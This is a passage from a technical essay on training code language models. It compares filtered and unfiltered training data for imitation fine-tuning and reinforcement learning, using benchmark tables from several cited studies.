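| Training | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
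| None | 24.0 | 80.5 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| 2,000 problems, 1,088 steps | 28.6 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| 12,000 problems, 832 steps | 29.7 | 83.5 | 74.3 | 62.5 |

The first 2,000 problems account for 4.1 points of the improvement in the average, and the next 10,000 add 1.3. Training on the larger set took fewer steps, but the score on HumanEval+ fell slightly. The two runs also drew their problems from different sources. Neither run included the roughly 16,000 TACO problems that failed validation, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the filter.

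As evidence for filtering, Liu and Zhang instead compare Code-R1 with Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, whose developers trained it on unfiltered problems from APPS, CodeContests, TACO and Codeforces. Eurus averages 39.9, and Code-R1 scores 22.6 points higher, "likely because we use validated datasets and sandboxes". They are right to be cautious, because Eurus started from a model specialized for math. Code-R1's starting model already scored 17.2 points higher than the finished Eurus model, so filtering can't explain most of the difference.

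### Imitation often works better without filtering

Some of the strongest evidence against strict filtering comes from fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. He and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution, with its reasoning, for each of about 46,600 problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on all the solutions, and separately on the 13,000 that passed their tests. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, ran a similar experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and R1's solutions to CodeContests problems. They also trained on as many failing solutions as there were passing ones.

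| Study | Solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | All | 46,600 | 32.86% |
| He and colleagues | Passing only | 13,000 | 25.24% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | All | 445,618 | 54.1% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3% |

(The two studies used different selections of LiveCodeBench problems, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.)

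In both studies, removing the failing solutions lowered scores by about 7 points. Having less data could explain the drop in the experiment by He and colleagues, but not why training on failing solutions worked better than training on an equal number of passing ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems, and they think the model learned from R1's reasoning about those problems even when the final program was wrong.

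Some of the failing solutions were probably also correct, given how many CodeContests suites reject nearly every correct program.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) separated the effect of correctness from that of difficulty by comparing training on passing solutions with training on failing solutions to the same problems. With about 41,000 examples in each set, the model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher on average across several benchmarks. Correct solutions are therefore better for training when the problems stay the same, but filtering hurts when it changes which problems remain.

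Gureja and colleagues filtered machine-written solutions with one to four machine-written tests, always keeping 70,000 examples. Using two tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but three or four tests gave worse results than two. The share of hard problems fell as the number of tests rose. When the researchers set the mix of problems directly, a training set with 40% hard problems beat one with 20% by an average of 6 points.

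The strict filters also threw away good solutions. Of the solutions that failed the machine-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Accepting solutions that pass only 70% of their tests recovers some of these. On one difficult benchmark, this raised the score by about a point when the tests targeted edge cases, but lowered it by half a point when the tests were basic. A looser threshold therefore helps only if the tests are good enough to reject badly wrong programs.

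#### Why reinforcement learning depends more on the tests

Imitation training makes every token of an example more likely. An R1 solution to a hard problem might contain thousands of tokens of useful reasoning and then one mistake in a loop, and the student model can still learn the approach. The tests only determine whether the example is included. If the dataset has one solution per problem, discarding a solution that fails also removes the problem.

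In reinforcement learning, the model writes all the programs itself, so new information has to come from the tests rather than from a stronger model's reasoning. A program that fails sound tests is useful because the model learns to avoid it, so there is no need to drop a hard problem just because most attempts fail.

Fine-tuning a model on its own solutions falls between these cases, and He and colleagues found that correctness mattered there. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@10 of 60.00% after training on its correct solutions and 54.92% after training on its incorrect ones. Training on the correct solutions still lowered its pass@1 below the original model's, so even accurate filtering wasn't enough to improve single attempts.

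A hard problem with unreliable tests can therefore be a poor choice for reinforcement learning but a good one for imitation. A project could remove it from the reinforcement-learning set and keep it in the imitation set, with a strong model's solution and no tests.
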